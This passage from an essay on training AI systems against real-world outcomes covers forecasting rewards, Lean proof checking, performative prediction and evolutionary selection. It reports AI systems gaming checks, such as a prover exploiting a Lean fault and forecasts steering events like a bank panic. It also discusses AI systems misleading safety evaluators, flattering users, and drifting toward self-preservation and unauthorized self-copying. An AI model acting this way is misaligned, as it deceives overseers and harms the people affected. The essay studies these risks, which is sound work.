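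The outer test provides too little information to be enough on its own. Branwen imagines running a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Its managers make millions or billions of decisions and then receive a single yes or no. If the business fails, they can't tell whether to blame the accountant, the research budget or a new regulation. Comparing many businesses would eventually show which decisions tend to help, but at enormous cost.

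The same problem arises when a program learns the simple video game Pong. In an example that Branwen quotes, the program plays 100 games, making 200 moves in each, and wins 12. The update strengthens all 2,400 moves from the games it won and weakens all 17,600 from the games it lost, including the good ones. Good moves are somewhat more common in winning games, so the program improves, but it needed roughly 200,000 games to become slightly better than its opponent.

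DeepMind combined the two levels in agents that played capture the flag in teams, in a version of the video game Quake. Each of 30 agents learned from internal rewards for events within a match, such as scoring points for flags. After each set of matches, a separate process replaced agents that won less often with altered copies of those that won more often. The copies inherited the internal rewards, with small changes. If an agent's rewards led it to collect points while its team lost, selection would tend to remove both the agent and its rewards without anyone having to identify the fault.

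A match result is closer to "uncheatable" than bankruptcy is, because a failing company can stay alive for years by showing lenders false accounts. As Branwen points out, selection among companies also improves them little, because a successful company can't copy itself accurately.

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, objects that developers can't simply copy evolution. Natural selection has a direction of improvement without anyone choosing one, because each genome's reproductive success is just what happens to it. People who run artificial evolution have to decide which programs to delete and which to copy, as animal breeders do, so they need a criterion. DeepMind chose winning for capture the flag, which was easy because the game records who wins, but no similar record shows whether an answer is honest or software is safe. Developers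 can decline to choose, as Ray largely did in Tierra, but then they get whichever programs spread.

Demski also describes John Holland's classifier systems, an early attempt to let the parts of a program earn their own survival. Rules passed credit to other rules that helped them produce good results. Some rules became parasites, which collected credit by activating useful rules without contributing anything. Credit could therefore be wrongly distributed among the rules even when the reward for the whole system was sound.

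Prediction is an exception in Demski's account, because a system that learns to predict can correct its answers directly by moving them toward what it observes.

### Forecasts and trades

Prediction markets such as Polymarket let people bet on future events and record the answer once it is known. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small language model on such questions. The model was at least as accurate as much larger models such as OpenAI's o1.

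Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model on 2,113 past Polymarket questions. The model searched for evidence from before a cutoff date and then gave a probability, p, that the event would happen. Its reward was

r = 1 − (p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This formula favors honesty. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% earns 0.79 on average and a forecast of 90% earns 0.75.

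A single outcome often gives an exaggerated forecast a higher score than an honest one. When the event happens, as it does 70% of the time, the exaggerated forecast scores 0.99 and the honest one 0.91. The honest forecast still has the higher average, because it scores 0.51 when the event doesn't happen, while the exaggerated one scores 0.19. A model therefore needs many outcomes to learn not to exaggerate.

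On 265 new questions, the trained model had an average squared error of 0.254, slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. Training also narrowed the gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right, from 0.185 to 0.128. But answering 50% every time would have given an error of 0.25, slightly better than either model, and the market's prices did much better, at 0.189. Afifi and colleagues hid those prices from the models, and found that models that could see the prices did not reliably beat the market.

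*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better results from training on the prices of heavily traded markets than on final outcomes, which it describes as too noisy. If the price is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 1 and a forecast of 90% scores 0.96, so the forecast closer to the price always scores higher. But the price is again a proxy, so a model that learns to match it will also learn the traders' mistakes.

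Afifi and colleagues trained a model on outcomes recorded by Polymarket. The model couldn't change these outcomes because the events were over, but it could have looked them up. Finding an article published after the event would have earned it an excellent score without any forecasting, so it could have exploited a loophole even though the record was accurate. The researchers blocked prediction-market sites, removed material dated after the cutoff, and had another AI model check each remaining search result for leaks, so training on real outcomes still depended on a fallible judge. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) uses questions created before training and resolved afterward, which is safer. A language model wrote some of them, each with a rule for deciding the answer three to seven days later.

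If an event hasn't happened yet, somebody may be able to tamper with how it is recorded. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes a trader who bet $119 that the temperature in Paris would pass about 64°F on April 15 and made a profit of $21,398. The sensor that settled the bet, at Charles de Gaulle Airport, recorded a spike that didn't appear at any other station in the area. Other traders suspected that somebody had heated the sensor with a hair dryer or a lighter, which would have changed the record without changing the weather. Polymarket has since switched to a sensor at another airport.

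Trading profits seem an even harder test, because an account either gains money or doesn't. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) trained models to predict returns on shares in large American companies, using prices and news available on each decision date. The training outcomes ended in December 2023, and the test decisions began in May 2025. The larger of its two models beat every frontier model in the comparison. Turtel and colleagues estimated that their model's bets would have returned more than 10% in a simulation of Polymarket trading.

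Neither result is profit from a live account. Stock exchanges recorded the past prices, and a model's simulated trades cannot change them, whereas a large order in a real market moves the price. Luck also makes it hard to tell whether a strategy works. Suppose a strategy beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, and that margin has a standard deviation of 20 points from year to year. It would take 64 years for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error. Many small, independent bets would reduce that time, but a developer who rewarded a model for one good year would mostly be rewarding luck.

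### Proofs checked in Lean

Mathematics offers much faster feedback because developers can check a proof with software such as Lean, without waiting for an event or asking for a judge's opinion. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned by attempting proofs in Lean. AlphaProof was part of an effort that reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

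Lean's kernel, the small part that checks each step of a proof, has been hard to fool, but the software around it is easier. Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", so a common test is to run the proof through Lean and search it for that word. In one version of Lean, a fault let one command leave a gap without the usual warning, and the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B produced proofs that relied on this fault.

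In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) checked which assumptions each accepted proof used on a set of competition problems. When the model generated complete proofs directly, this check removed 4 apparent successes at 32 attempts per problem and 8 at 128 attempts. When the model searched through possible proof plans, the check removed 11 at 32 attempts and 19 at 128. The check is automatic, so developers can remove these false successes far more easily than they can correct a human grader's bias.

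An agent that can edit the proof file can also make the theorem easier. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) prevents this by locking the theorem statement before the agent starts and accepting only approved assumptions. A separate agent writes the statement, so the proving agent can't choose a simpler one.

Lean cannot check whether a statement means what people intended. *AIProver* (2026), which translates written mathematics into Lean, leaves that question to a separate judge. Suppose somebody wants a proof that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but forgets to write "greater than 2". An AI system can disprove the statement at once, because 2 is not the sum of two primes, and Lean will correctly accept the disproof, even though it doesn't settle the intended question.

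Errors in translating mathematical questions into Lean are common enough to matter. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) collects 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, and contributors have fixed 291 errors of meaning in them. The maintainers regularly let AI systems try to prove or disprove the statements, and when they inspect the results they mostly find faulty statements. Sometimes the original question is unclear too. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how an AI system called Aristotle produced a valid Lean proof of one version of a vaguely worded problem, but nobody could be sure it was the version the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended. Aristotle produced another proof two days later, after which people regarded the problem as solved.

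This gap is much narrower than the one between passing tests and writing good software. A mathematician can often check a short statement before any system tries to prove it, even if the proof runs to thousands of lines. The collection already held a formal statement of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, when an informal counterexample appeared in 2026. A Lean proof using that statement confirmed the result. A complete description of what a large program should do is far longer and may leave out things users care about.

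### Outcomes a system can bring about

Even with an accurate record and a clear question, a system may be able to cause the event it is scored on. Some traders appear to have done this with Bitcoin. Polymarket sells a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found bursts of Bitcoin trading in the last ten seconds, followed by partial reversals of the price. A side with at least a 90% chance of winning just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when one of these bursts ran against it.

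Dai and colleagues attribute $8.2 million of profit over two months to 821 accounts. They identified the accounts by their gains and can't observe what the owners intended, but hedging doesn't explain the timing well. Unlike the suspected heating of the Paris sensor, these trades really moved the price, so the recorded price was correct. Polymarket later began settling the contract on the average price over the last 60 seconds, which cut the effect of a ten-second push to a sixth of what it had been. For the 79 days before the change, the same method identified 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in the suspect periods. Those accounts made $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

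The traders were not models in training, but if developers rewarded a model for profit, training would reinforce trades like these just as it would reinforce good forecasts.

A forecast can also change events when people act on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a video service that predicts a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently and so makes a click more likely. A traffic forecast can instead prove wrong because drivers believe it, if they crowd onto a road that was predicted to be clear. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that a model can predict well either by learning how things are or by steering them toward outcomes that are easier to predict.

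Suppose a widely trusted AI system publishes an estimate, p, of the chance that a bank will fail this month. A higher estimate makes more customers withdraw their money, so the real chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.8p. The system earns the same reward as Afifi and colleagues' model.

| Published forecast | Real chance that the bank fails | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.79 |
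| 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.79 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.90 |

Only the forecast of 50% is accurate, and it gets the lowest score. The formula rewards honesty when the forecast has no effect on the event, but here the system scores better by making the outcome more predictable. Reassuring everyone and causing a panic get the same score. If a forecast of 100% made failure slightly more likely, at 95%, causing a panic would score higher. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that forecasts can match the observed frequencies and still have the worst possible average error.

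Whether training finds such a strategy depends partly on the learning method. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a test in which a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each zero on average. The intended answer is zero for both, but if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, the intended answer has an average loss of 2 per step, 1 for each number. Predicting just over 0.5 for one number raises its loss to about 1.25 but cuts the other's to zero, so the total falls to about 1.25.

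Ordinary gradient descent almost never found this trick, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the present loss, and the benefit comes a step later. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst fifth of a group of models with copies of the best fifth. With large groups, the models often learned to make the wrong prediction because selection favored it. DeepMind had used the same method to select its capture-the-flag agents. Selecting models by actual results can correct a flawed inner reward, but it can also favor ways of influencing those results that the inner learning would not have found.

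The unwanted behavior can also appear without an outer test. In a second small experiment, an ordinary method that was supposed to consider only immediate reward picked it up in three of five runs.

Krueger and colleagues partly remedied this by repeatedly moving the models between separate copies of the environment, so that one model's influence benefited another. This nearly eliminated the behavior in most of the small tests, but it did not work well in a simulated news service. There, population-based training made predictions of users' clicks more accurate and changed users' interests faster and further. The researchers had built the simulation so that recommendations would change users' interests, so it can't be used to estimate how large the effect is in real news services.

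A model trained on past events can't influence the outcomes it is trained on, because they have already happened. It may be able to if developers release it and keep training it on later events. For many uses, developers can't avoid this by keeping the model away from events, because people use agents to change things, such as a company's sales or a patient's health. Training therefore has to reward some kinds of influence and not others. Someone has to specify which kinds to reward, which brings back the problem of specifying an objective.

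### Selection by copying and use

Natural selection uses the number of copies, which is the hardest outcome to fake. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that AI systems will undergo natural selection. As Boudry and Friederich summarize his argument in *The Selfish Machine?*, he concludes that selection will give AI systems the drives typical of evolved creatures, toward self-preservation, dominance and gathering resources.

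AI systems meet the conditions for selection, at least loosely, because companies release many versions, base new ones on old ones, and run more copies of those that customers use. But the result depends on what gets a system copied. Companies and customers currently decide that, much as Sotala's breeder decided which moths would breed, and they may well prefer systems that are easy to control. Cattle evolve too, and farmers have bred them to be docile. Hendrycks's conclusion becomes more plausible if AI systems can obtain computers and copy themselves without anyone's permission, because a system that avoided being shut down would then leave more copies.

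Once AI systems help to design their successors, the number of copies today is also a poor guide to which line will spread. Suppose a popular system quadruples in number, but its successors hold steady in the next generation and fall by half in the one after. Each original copy has then led to 4 × 1 × ½ = 2 copies. A line that grows by 50% in every generation will have about 3.4 for each original. Over time, selection favors systems whose successors keep producing successful successors, and nobody can measure that when the first version appears.

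Developers could in principle select AI systems by how many copies are actually running, which a system couldn't increase just by inflating a download counter. A system could still spread by deceiving people. Ofria's digital organisms made more real copies by looking harmless in his test, and an AI system could similarly get a wider release by misleading its safety evaluators. It might also attract real users by flattering them.

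A system can multiply without giving a company software that works or giving its customers answers they can trust. Computer worms already spread by making real copies of themselves, and the owners of the computers they run on get nothing from it.
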